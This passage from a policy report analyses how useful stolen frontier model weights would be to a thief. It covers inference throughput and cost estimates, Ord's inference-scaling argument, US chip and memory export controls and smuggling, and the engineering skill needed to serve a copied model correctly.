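Epoch AI compared its own version of these formulas with 111 test runs of a Kimi model on Nvidia chips. The formulas fit the results best with the chips at 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory bandwidth, plus a delay of 5 milliseconds in every step. Those figures reduce the estimate for the example model from 7,300 tokens a second to about 2,100.

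Operators can recover much of this with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. Epoch AI estimates that the best implementations increase speed about threefold when memory is the bottleneck, which would bring the example model to around 6,200 tokens a second.

LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) has the closest real measurement. LMSYS develops serving software, and its engineers used a version of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with the same memory and bandwidth as an H200 but only about a seventh of the arithmetic speed. Under load they got 4,670 tokens a second per eight-chip server. They linked servers in pairs and had other machines process the prompts, so this figure overstates what a thief could get by doing everything on one server. A single user got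 between 183 and 271 tokens a second, depending on prompt length. A two-server setup without speculative decoding produced only 38 tokens a second.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a fifth smaller than the example model. Allowing for that, a skilled team with eight H200s could plausibly run the example model at about 4,000 tokens a second under load, or about 200 for a single conversation.

A less experienced team could do far worse. In July 2026, within days of Kimi K3's release, a user posted results from sixteen H200s on Moonshot AI's page for the model. A single request ran at 16.8 tokens a second, and 54 simultaneous requests produced about 147 tokens a second in total. The formulas give ceilings of roughly 1,300 and 3,000, so the user reached about 1 per cent and 5 per cent of them respectively. The user was running unfinished software on chips the developers had not prioritised, and total output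 was still rising at 54 requests. Even so, the gap between this result and LMSYS's is much larger than any plausible error in the hardware calculation.

### Daily output and cost

Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a cloud company, describes running Kimi K3 on 32 older H100 chips for $64 an hour, or $2 per chip. That is a spot price, which is lower than the price of guaranteed access. H200s usually cost more than H100s, so the table below assumes $3 per chip-hour. The figures for more chips are multiples of the result for one busy server.

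| Chips | Idealised ceiling, tokens per second | Working estimate, tokens per second | Tokens per day | Cost per day | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, one conversation | 1,280 | 200 | 17 million | $576 | $33 |
| 8, 200 conversations | 7,300 | 4,000 | 350 million | $576 | $1.70 |
| 10,000 | 9.1 million | 5 million | 430 billion | $720,000 | $1.70 |
| 100,000 | 91 million | 50 million | 4.3 trillion | $7.2 million | $1.70 |

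RAND's price of half a cent per thousand tokens, or $5 per million, lies between the two costs for a single server. A thief who can keep 200 conversations going at once pays less than that, and one who runs a single conversation pays over six times as much.

The working estimates hold only for short prompts, because the chips must also do arithmetic for every token they read. If each request has an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token reply, a server running at Epoch AI's 65 per cent efficiency can do enough 16-bit arithmetic for about 4,800 output tokens a second, just above the working estimate. With 25,000-token prompts, which are more typical of AI agents, the limit drops to about 1,700. Keeping the cache from earlier requests helps when prompts repeat, and 8-bit arithmetic could roughly double both limits. Linking thousands of chips would relieve the shortage of memory, but the arithmetic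 for prompts would still limit output. Multiplying one server's output by the number of servers is therefore a better approximation than it may seem.

Epoch AI estimates that Meta's 85,000 employees each use about a million output tokens per day, assuming 25,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. With prompts that long, one H200 server could supply about 150 employees at that rate of use. Ten thousand H200 chips could supply 180,000 employees, and a hundred thousand could supply 1.8 million.

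Newer chips produce far more output. Epoch AI's fitted estimate for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200s is 400,000 tokens a second, or about 5,600 per chip. This report's working estimate is 500 per chip, though for a model twice the size. Nvidia claims that its GB200 racks run DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 30 times the performance per watt of H200s at similar speeds for each user. The number of chips an actor has is therefore of little use without knowing the type, and export controls affect both.

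### Why more chips do not buy a much faster answer

A thief with 100,000 chips can run far more conversations than a thief with eight, but can't make any one of them thousands of times faster. Chips that share a model have to exchange partial results in every layer. Adding chips reduces the time each one spends reading parameters but makes the exchanges take longer. Erdil finds that beyond some number of chips, adding more makes a single reply slower.

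Erdil calculated where that point lies for well-known models on H100s at $2 an hour. These are predictions from Erdil's model with speculative decoding, and the "best compromise" assumes that customers will pay a lot for speed.

| Model | Highest speed for one user | Chips at that speed | Speed at best compromise | Cost per million tokens at best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 tokens/s | 14 | 116 tokens/s | $1.10 |
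| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 tokens/s | 48 | 61 tokens/s | $1.31 |
| GPT-4 (rumoured design) | 106 tokens/s | 460 | 61 tokens/s | $4.53 |

In each case, giving up around half the maximum speed lets dozens or hundreds of users share the chips. The LMSYS engineers have since run a larger DeepSeek model faster than Erdil's maximum for DeepSeek-V3, using different chips and better speculative decoding, so the exact limits have changed, but the trade-off remains. A task that needs 10 million tokens generated one after another takes about 14 hours at 200 tokens a second, however many other chips the thief owns. Extra chips help only with work that can run in parallel, such as trying many approaches to a problem at once.

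### Ord's argument that heavy inference makes theft worth less

If a model needs a great deal of inference to perform well, a thief with few chips gets less out of it. The philosopher Toby Ord turned this into a general argument about the value of weights. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers a world in which AI companies improve their models mostly by having them do more computation on each question. The argument has four premises:

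1. The computing power that goes into pre-training, the main training on large amounts of text, levels off at about the scale of GPT-4.
2. New abilities come from inference instead, which grows perhaps a hundredfold per task. Teaching the model to use it costs comparatively little.
3. What a thief saves is the cost of training a GPT-4-scale model, and that cost falls by about four times a year as algorithms and chips improve.
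4. The thief still has to pay for the inference. Anyone who uses the model as heavily as people use the leading models will spend much more on that than the training cost.

Ord concludes, conditionally, that securing weights becomes less important. Ord also describes another scenario, in which companies use the extra inference during training.

The fourth premise holds for very large users. At $7.2 million a day, 100,000 chips would cost more in a month than the nearly $200 million that RAND cited for training Gemini Ultra. But a single server costs about $210,000 a year, roughly a thousandth of that training cost. Ord's appendix gives a more extreme example, in which someone with only one question could have the model generate trillions of tokens before inference noticeably affected the total amount of computing.

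Theft can be worthwhile even for a large user facing high inference costs, because the thief would have to pay for inference with any other model too. The savings depend on how much inference each model needs for the same task. As a rule of thumb, Ord counts a tenfold increase in inference as worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. By that rule, a stolen model with ten times the pre-training of the thief's best alternative could match it with about 27 times less inference. The stolen model would probably be about three times larger and so need more compute per token, but the thief would still save a factor of eight or nine, which is a strong reason to steal for someone short of chips. High inference costs therefore make theft pointless only if the thief's alternatives are about as well trained as the stolen model. If the alternatives are less well trained, those costs can make the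 stolen weights more valuable.

The second premise looks weak in 2026, because developers have trained a great deal of reasoning ability into the weights. DeepSeek released a preview of V4-Pro and then, in August, an official version with the same basic structure. According to vLLM, the score rose from 12.8 to 62.7 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and from 72.1 to 87.9 on Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. The two versions are nearly the same size, need nearly the same hardware, and can both reason for hundreds of thousands of tokens. The scores don't show how many tokens each version used, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning. But someone who had copied the preview would have missed a large improvement that came from training.

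Ord's other scenario describes how this can happen. A company lets a model work on problems at great length, keeps the best results and trains a new model to reach them more directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. At the end of training, it played at about the level of a human professional without searching through possible moves, with a rating of 3,055. With search, its rating was 5,185. The weights had absorbed much of what earlier searches had found, though a new search still helped enormously. A thief who copies weights like these benefits from inference the developer has already run, which is close to the opposite of the situation in Ord's argument.

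Falling prices also weaken the fourth premise, though less than they first appear to. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Epoch AI has since replied to Ord with an estimate that costs fall five- to tenfold a year, according to gu-log's blog summary, *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). At a tenfold annual drop, a hundredfold increase in inference per task would cost no more after two years than the original amount did.

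But part of the fall comes from small new models matching large old ones. This doesn't help a thief running a fixed 2-trillion-parameter file, who gains only from better chips and serving software. It also supports Ord's third premise, because the cheap new models are alternatives to the stolen one. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while the world's capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold, so even as tokens get cheaper, chips that run a stolen model will increasingly have other valuable work to do.

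Ord's argument is weakest for uses that need few tokens. A 10-million-token task in a single conversation would cost about $330 on one rented H200 server. If heavy reasoning multiplied the tokens by 100, and the thief could split the work into parallel attempts, the same server would finish in about three days for less than $2,000. Some serious harms may need no more computing than that, and the cost of inference offers almost no protection against them.

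## Which chips rivals can obtain under export controls

Eight to sixteen suitable chips are enough to run a stolen frontier model, but a state with larger plans would want many thousands. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules that restrict who can buy these chips and has revised them repeatedly since 2022. The rules mainly target China but also cover Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under US arms embargoes.

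### How the rules define a restricted chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the official formula, which amounts to:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H200 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. It does 8-bit operations twice as fast, which gives the same TPP. If the results differ between precisions, a chip's TPP is the highest of them.

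Under the first rule, from October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange at least 600 GB a second with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical to its restricted chips but had slower links. DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s. BIS restricted both chips in 2023. The rules now cover any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, regardless of link speed. They also cover chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by the area of the silicon) is high enough. Without the density test, a designer could split one powerful chip into several small ones that each fell below the limit. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368, just under another threshold, 2,400.

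| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB, later 141 GB | 4 to 4.8 TB/s |
| H200 | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B300 | 56,000 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best chip Nvidia could export to China. The gap fell to 3.54 times when the US government agreed to allow sales of the H200. They point out that TPP ignores the size and speed of a chip's memory, and on those measures the gap was always much smaller. The B300 has twice the memory bandwidth of the first H20 and 1.7 times that of the H200.

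### Why limits on arithmetic hold back training more than inference

During training, the chips already have the whole text, so they can use each weight they read from memory to process thousands of tokens at once. Arithmetic speed therefore limits how fast training runs. When a model writes, it produces only one token at a time in each conversation, so the limit is usually how fast the chips can read from memory.

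Training a model takes much longer on H20s than on H200s. Training the example model, with its 60 billion active parameters, on 20 trillion tokens would take about six operations per active parameter per token. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 10,000 H200s would finish in about three weeks, and 10,000 H20s in about twenty weeks.

Suppose a thief runs the finished model for 200 conversations on eight chips. On H200s, reading the weights and cache takes 27.5 milliseconds per step, as calculated earlier, and the arithmetic, which happens at the same time, takes 3 milliseconds. On H20s with the larger memory, the arithmetic would take about 20 milliseconds. That is still less than the reading time, so by this formula the H20s would generate text as fast as the H200s, despite having less than a sixth of their arithmetic speed.

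Long prompts are an exception. The model has the whole prompt from the start, so processing it is more like training and depends more on arithmetic speed. With the 25,000-token prompts typical of AI agents, arithmetic speed limited an H200 server to about 1,700 output tokens a second, and it would limit an H20 server to about 250. Controls on TPP therefore restrict a thief who wants thousands of agents working through large documents or code bases, but they hardly affect one who wants long answers to short questions.

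### Why controls on memory matter for inference

Inference depends so heavily on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that a shortage of it restricts a thief more directly than a limit on chips' total processing performance does. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted HBM sold on its own. The rule covers memory that delivers more than 2 GB a second per square millimetre, and every HBM stack then in production exceeded that. BIS said that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM, so the control would slow China's efforts to make them.

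The shortage appears to have lasted. A 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China's main memory maker, CXMT, had not reached mass production of HBM, and concluded that China had virtually no domestic supply. Del Sozzo and colleagues say Chinese producers already make an older generation, HBM2, and plan to ship HBM3 by 2026. Both accounts can be true if Chinese firms can make HBM but not yet in quantity. The committee wants tighter controls, though, so it has an interest in showing that China still depends on foreign supply.

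The control has a large exception for HBM already packaged with a processor. A Chinese company that can't import HBM for a Huawei chip may still receive 141 GB of it inside each licensed H200. For inference, imports of complete accelerators partly make up for the shortage of separate HBM.

### The rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, allows some sales of the H200 and similar chips to China. The bureau previously presumed that it would refuse a licence, but now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. The H200 is below both limits, while the B300 exceeds both. The bandwidth limit suggests that American policy has begun to take account of inference.

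A seller's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips. The buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely. The US government also takes 25 per cent of the sale, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up export approvals.

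Chinese buyers need permission from Beijing as well as from the United States. Beijing wants companies to use domestic chips where they can. According to the House committee, Beijing is steering less demanding work to those chips while using H200s to keep China's best models competitive. It has approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which the committee says could bring more than 400,000 H200s to leading Chinese AI firms. Cloud providers have reportedly ordered hundreds of thousands more. Deliveries could be much lower than the amounts approved and ordered if either government changes its mind.

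Until November 2026 a Chinese company could also rent restricted chips in other countries without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence when a supplier knows that chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides "significant" computing power to a company based in China or another embargoed country. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters or parents can avoid this second requirement if they meet reporting conditions.

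The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million at one data centre or a group of linked ones. That equals about 760 H200s or 214 B300s. Much of the rule's effect is still to come, because data centres that already rent out more than this to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

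The November rule also removed an American export control on model weights. BIS had created the control in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. The change makes little difference to theft, because thieves don't apply for export licences. It affects companies that want to place their own weights on servers abroad.

### How much computing power China has

The United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14 per cent, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Licensed H200s could have raised China's share since then, or rapid building in the United States could have lowered it. Any such estimate probably misses some smuggled chips, because their owners have reason to hide them. If it counts chips by location,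 it also leaves out those that Chinese firms rent abroad.

More recent figures exist for the separate ways in which Chinese companies get chips, but they measure different things.

| Route | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed imports | More than 400,000 H200s | Chips that could arrive after Beijing's approvals |
| Huawei | Up to 200,000 chips in 2025 | US officials' estimate of the most Huawei could make |
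| Restricted Nvidia chips that reached China | More than 1.5 gigawatts | SemiAnalysis's estimate, in electrical power |
| Overseas rental | About 36,000 B200s | One ByteDance project in Malaysia |

The 1.5-gigawatt figure comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the chip research firm's work. A recent Nvidia chip and its share of the server draw roughly 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 800,000 to 1.2 million chips. The figure is one firm's estimate of a hidden trade, and the true number could be very different. If the true number is at least half the estimate, smuggling has brought China more computing power than Huawei's factories produced in 2025.

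Huawei's best widely available chip, the Ascend 910C, is roughly comparable to Nvidia's older H100, according to the House committee. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate the production capacity of Chinese companies such as Huawei at 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and expect that share to fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027. Chips from other Chinese designers, including Cambricon and Biren, also lag behind Nvidia's best.

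The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million pieces of silicon for the Chinese firm Sophgo, which passed them to Huawei, according to the House committee. Each 910C contains two such pieces, so they could have supplied up to 1.5 million chips if all of them worked and Huawei had enough HBM. The supply of this memory may well have limited production more than the supply of silicon. Huawei stockpiled both before the controls took effect, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*.

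The table's figures give a very rough total for China's recent supply. If all the licensed H200s arrive and the SemiAnalysis figure is right, the total is up to 1.8 million chips of about H100 class or better. If no H200s arrive and smuggling brought in only half the low estimate, it is about 600,000. Neither total includes China's older Nvidia chips, Huawei's output in other years or the H20. The Institute for Progress warned at one point that exports of over 1.3 million H20s were pending. That many H20s would match fewer than 200,000 H200s in arithmetic speed but more than a million in memory bandwidth. A single figure for China's "computing power" can therefore be badly misleading about how much inference the country could do.

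Overseas rental is the hardest route to quantify. The House committee reports that ByteDance's Malaysian project cost more than $2.5 billion and that Alibaba trained recent models in South-East Asia. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. This suggests that the trade was large and that the rule is already having some effect.

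### What the Senate heard about smuggling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee at a hearing on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). It was the first time Huang had acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips were reaching China this way, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

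Nvidia denies wrongdoing. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the committee he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. Several senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Huang did not believe it was diverting chips, and promised that Nvidia would keep investigating. The company has appointed a chief compliance officer and built software to help detect smuggling, but Huang argued that no company could stop smuggling alone. Lawmakers signalled that they would keep investigating, Mollman and Feldman report, and the committee authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

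Smuggling does not disprove Nvidia's denial, since a company can lawfully sell chips to a customer who then breaks the law. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, was as concerned about rental as about smuggling. In his opening statement, he cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

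Huang's admission makes it hard to deny that chips are smuggled, but it doesn't show the scale. Court cases give a minimum. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with using a front company to export tens of millions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips, in at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. Each shipment was worth about a million dollars or more, the price of a few eight-chip servers. A senior US official described what would be a much larger operation in February 2026, saying the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and B300. That statement, reported by Just Security, is an official's assertion and not a court finding.

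### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia, Iran and North Korea have worse legal access to chips than China. The January 2026 policy on the H200 applies only to buyers in China and Macau, so BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for the other embargoed countries. The November rule on overseas rental covers their companies too. Anyone applying to sell H200s to China must list remote users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and several other countries, evidently because BIS worries that they might rent chips from Chinese buyers.

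Russia had some computing capacity before the controls. In 2021 Yandex, then its largest internet company, announced three supercomputers with a total of about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips. Those machines had enough memory to hold well over a hundred copies of the example model at 4 bits per parameter, though the A100 dates from 2020 and most new models run much better on later chips. Russia also has engineers who have trained their own large language models.

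Iran and North Korea have much smaller technology industries, and any count of their chips would have to include those that owners conceal. But the total matters less for them than for China. A country needs hundreds of thousands of chips to replace its own AI industry's best model with a stolen one, while a ministry or intelligence service that wants a few copies for its own staff needs 16 chips per copy. One or two of the shipments in the American court case might have contained about that many. North Korea could plausibly buy enough chips for a few copies through intermediaries, and export controls would mainly raise the price and delay delivery.

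### Export controls as a second line of defence

Once someone has copied a weights file, the developer can't get it back, but export controls can still limit what the thief does with it. The argument for treating controls as a second line of defence is that a stolen model produces nothing without accelerators, and controls keep the thief's supply small and slow-growing. The thief would therefore run fewer copies than the developer, and each chip running the stolen model would be unavailable for other work. BIS gives a related reason for its November rule, which is meant to deny countries of concern enough computing power for "training or running" advanced models.

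Export controls slow training most, but someone with stolen weights doesn't need to repeat the developer's training. They still need chips for inference, for which an H20 can be nearly as useful as a chip with more than six times its TPP. Just Security argues that distillation undercuts the purpose of chip controls because it gives Chinese laboratories American capabilities without the computing power that produced them. This objection is stronger for stolen weights, since a distilled model still needs training and is usually a poorer copy.

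Rivals can also run a large amount of inference under the controls. The next table uses the earlier working estimate of 500 tokens a second per H200 and allows 16 chips per copy, which gives each copy ample memory for conversations.

| Chips | Copies of the example model | Output tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H200s | 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 750 H200s, just under the November rule's threshold | 46 | 32 billion |
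| 4,000 H200s, 1 per cent of the possible licensed imports | 250 | 170 billion |
| 400,000 H200s, all of the possible licensed imports | 25,000 | 17 trillion |

With the long prompts that agents use, 750 H200s could serve about 14,000 office workers at the rate of use Epoch AI estimated for Meta's staff. That would be plenty for a large intelligence agency. Export controls would do little to hinder a thief who needs only this much capacity and already has the chips or can get them in modest numbers.

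Supporters of the controls can reply that chips are scarce in China, so diverting even a few thousand means giving up valuable work. A laboratory that runs a stolen model on 4,000 H200s can't use them to train its own next model or serve paying customers. Renting that many at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $105 million a year, and the work they could have done may be worth more than that.

How much a thief loses by using chips to run a stolen model depends on what those chips would otherwise be doing. If they were already answering questions with a weaker model, the thief could load the stolen one in its place and lose only the difference in running costs. The stolen model might even save chips by solving problems in fewer attempts. The thief loses much more by taking chips from a training run, because that delays a successor that might have been worth more than the stolen model. A government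 can also order a laboratory to hand over 1 per cent of its chips, even if the owner would rather use them for something else.

A shortage of chips does restrict a thief who wants to use the model everywhere. If a state wanted to run a stolen model across its economy, armed forces and research laboratories, all three would compete for the same chips. The state could use ten times as many chips if it had them, so each chip that export controls keep out reduces the value of the theft. In the earlier formula, export controls limit scale. They don't affect how much better the stolen model is than the alternatives, and they affect duration only if the thief needs time to find chips.

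Overseas data centres are less useful for a stolen model than for an ordinary one. A thief who put the model on rented machines there would be trusting a foreign company with the evidence, and that company would probably depend on American chips. A cautious state would therefore keep the model at home. It could still send its ordinary work abroad to free up chips at home, but the November rule makes that harder. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond by training more at home and running more inference overseas, which is roughly the opposite of what the holder of a stolen model would want.

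Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that export controls work for long. They note that Britain failed to keep its textile machinery from spreading during the industrial revolution, and they expect chip controls to encourage Chinese firms to develop substitutes. This is a serious objection to a policy of keeping China behind for decades, but it matters less after a theft. A stolen model may lose its lead within a year or two, and controls need only keep chips scarce for that long. The controls would have to be tight before the theft, however, because a thief can immediately use every chip already in the country.

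## The skill needed to serve a model well

A thief who has the files and the chips still has to turn them into a service that answers correctly and at a useful speed. Getting a first sensible sentence may be quick, but matching the service the developer's own customers get is harder, because many serving mistakes produce no error message and leave the model fluent but performing worse. With open-weight models, for example, more than a dozen companies have downloaded the same files and sold access to the result, and some have served the model much better than others.

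### From the files to a correct reply

The engineer first needs the architecture code. A thief who did not copy it with the weights has to guess parts of the design, and may not notice a wrong guess. A contributor to the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be* suspected that a language model might still work with the wrong activation function. The thief would then have a usable model, though perhaps a worse one than the developer's.

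The thief next needs the tokenizer and the prompt format. Serving software joins the messages of a conversation into one text, with special markers that show who is speaking, which tools the model may use and where its reply should begin. The developer trains the model on one exact format, and a small script called a chat template reproduces it. A thief without the template would have to work out the format by experiment.

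Even people who have the template can get this wrong. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM's free serving software. The test had 4,000 requests, many of which required the model to use a tool, such as a search engine, by writing a command in a fixed format. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid commands, while the engineer's first attempt produced 218.

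The engineer found three faults, none of them in the weights. The worst was that vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. vLLM also converted empty messages into a form that the template couldn't handle, which put stray code into the prompt. Third, the program that reads the model's commands accepted only one style of identifier, so it threw away valid commands whose identifiers differed slightly.

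After the repairs, the same test gave 1,007 valid commands, about 78 per cent of Moonshot's number. Another 318 commands failed, some because the model tried to use tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model's choice of tokens to the tools on offer, and vLLM had no equivalent. One engineer recovered most of the lost performance, but Moonshot's staff had explained some of the faults and corrected the template themselves, which is help that a thief could not ask for.

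Software settings can also lower quality. Temperature and top-p control how randomly the software picks the next token. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that wrong values for such settings caused a significant share of the odd test scores that users reported. A thief who knows the right values can fix this in a minute, but a bad score doesn't show that the settings caused it.

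### The same weights at different companies

Moonshot AI began testing the companies that serve its Kimi K2 model after complaints about the model's tool use. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each company the same 4,000 requests. Format accuracy is the share of the model's tool commands that are valid. The agreement score measures how often the model uses a tool in the same cases as it does on Moonshot's own service. Because the model's output is partly random, even repeated runs on Moonshot's service matched only about 84 per cent of the time, so Moonshot treats anything above 80 per cent as acceptable. The results below are from November 2025, for the September version of the model.

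| Who served the model | Format accuracy | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra, Fireworks, Infinigence, Novita | 100% | Above 80% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.8% | Above 80% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | Above 80% |
| vLLM's free software | 76.0% | Above 80% |
| SGLang's free software | 73.1% | Above 80% |
| Volc, Baseten, AtlasCloud, Together | 72–73% | Above 80% |
| Groq | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 84.5% | 50.6% |

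Six of the twelve companies did well on both measures. The four that scored 72 to 73 per cent did almost the same as the free software, so they had probably not added a check on the format of commands. Nebius had a more serious problem, because its copy of the model used tools only about half as often as Moonshot's.

Providers that served one model well didn't always do so with the next. When Moonshot tested a reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepInfra's format accuracy was 87 per cent, down from 100 per cent on the earlier model. Google's cloud service scored 86 per cent, although Google has served its own large models for years.

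The test is narrow, and Moonshot competes with the companies it tests, so it benefits if they look worse. Format errors are also among the easier faults to fix, because software can force the output into the right format. But Moonshot later tested a range of providers on other tasks and found "widespread" differences from its own service.

A thief would be worse off than these companies in that they had the template, public documentation and a developer who wanted them to succeed. Moonshot now gives providers early access to new models so that they can test their systems before release. But a thief with few users has the advantage of being able to choose slower settings that stay closer to the original, while commercial providers compete on price and may accept a little lost quality to save on chips. The results suggest that a competent team can serve a conventional model correctly from public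 materials, but that many competent teams fail at first.

### Checking a copy against the original

Moonshot's current tests give an idea of what proper checking involves. They first confirm that the software applies the right settings. Further tests cover images, tool use and programming, and one uses competition mathematics problems with very long answers, because errors from quantisation or a faulty cache can build up over thousands of tokens without showing in a short reply. The full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight H20 chips each, so any thief with the hardware to run a frontier model could do the same.

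The thief also needs something to compare the results with. If the developer sells access to the stolen model, the thief can use the public service and published test scores. An unreleased model may have neither, so a thief could tell that it was working well but would find it hard to tell whether it was working as well as it should.

Anthropic took weeks to find faults in how it served Claude, even though it had the original model to compare with. According to the company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), three bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. The first sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer prompts. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, until an unrelated change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers raised the figure to 16 per cent in the worst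 hour. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained stray Thai or Chinese characters. The third came from a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. On Google's chips, it sometimes made the software ignore the most probable next token. The same prompt could work once and then fail, and the bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

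Anthropic's routine evaluations missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. User complaints revealed the problem. A thief with a few hundred users would receive far fewer complaints and would have no engineers who knew how the model ought to behave.

On the other hand, most of Claude's answers were unaffected even at the worst point, and a stolen model with the same faults would still have been very useful. Anthropic also had difficulties that a thief could avoid. It serves Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, while a thief could use only one kind. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who described serving a model on several kinds of chip as far harder than serving it on one. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read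 while looking for the cause, whereas a thief could read all of them.

### Splitting the model across many chips

Once the model's output is correct, the remaining work is to get more output from each chip. For a mixture-of-experts model, the most important decision is how to divide the parameters among the chips. The simpler method, tensor parallelism, gives each chip a slice of every layer, so all the chips work on every token. Expert parallelism puts whole experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs. This leaves more memory for conversations, so the chips can serve more of them each time they read the weights.

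Expert parallelism creates two difficulties. The chips spend much of their time exchanging data, so engineers have to keep them calculating while the data moves. The router also sends some experts more work than others, which overloads the chips holding the busiest experts and leaves other chips idle. Operators can place extra copies of those experts on other chips, but LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes imbalance that remains, and engineers were still developing better remedies in June 2026.

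Large operators also usually process prompts and write replies on separate groups of machines, because the two jobs place different demands on the chips. The software must then pass each conversation's cache from one group to the other. Red Hat (2025), which develops serving software, says combining these techniques creates "a combinatorial explosion of possible execution strategies". The best choice depends on the model, the chips, the network between them and the length of typical requests.

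DeepSeek built a system of this kind for its V3 and R1 models, which have 671 billion parameters, about a third as many as the example model. In early 2025 it published a description and some of the code. By May the team behind SGLang, a free serving program, had nearly matched DeepSeek's performance on 96 rented H100s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens a second for each eight-chip server. *Deploying DeepSeek with SGLang*, a summary of that work, reports that the new method produced up to five times as much output as plain tensor parallelism on the same hardware, at about $0.20 per million tokens.

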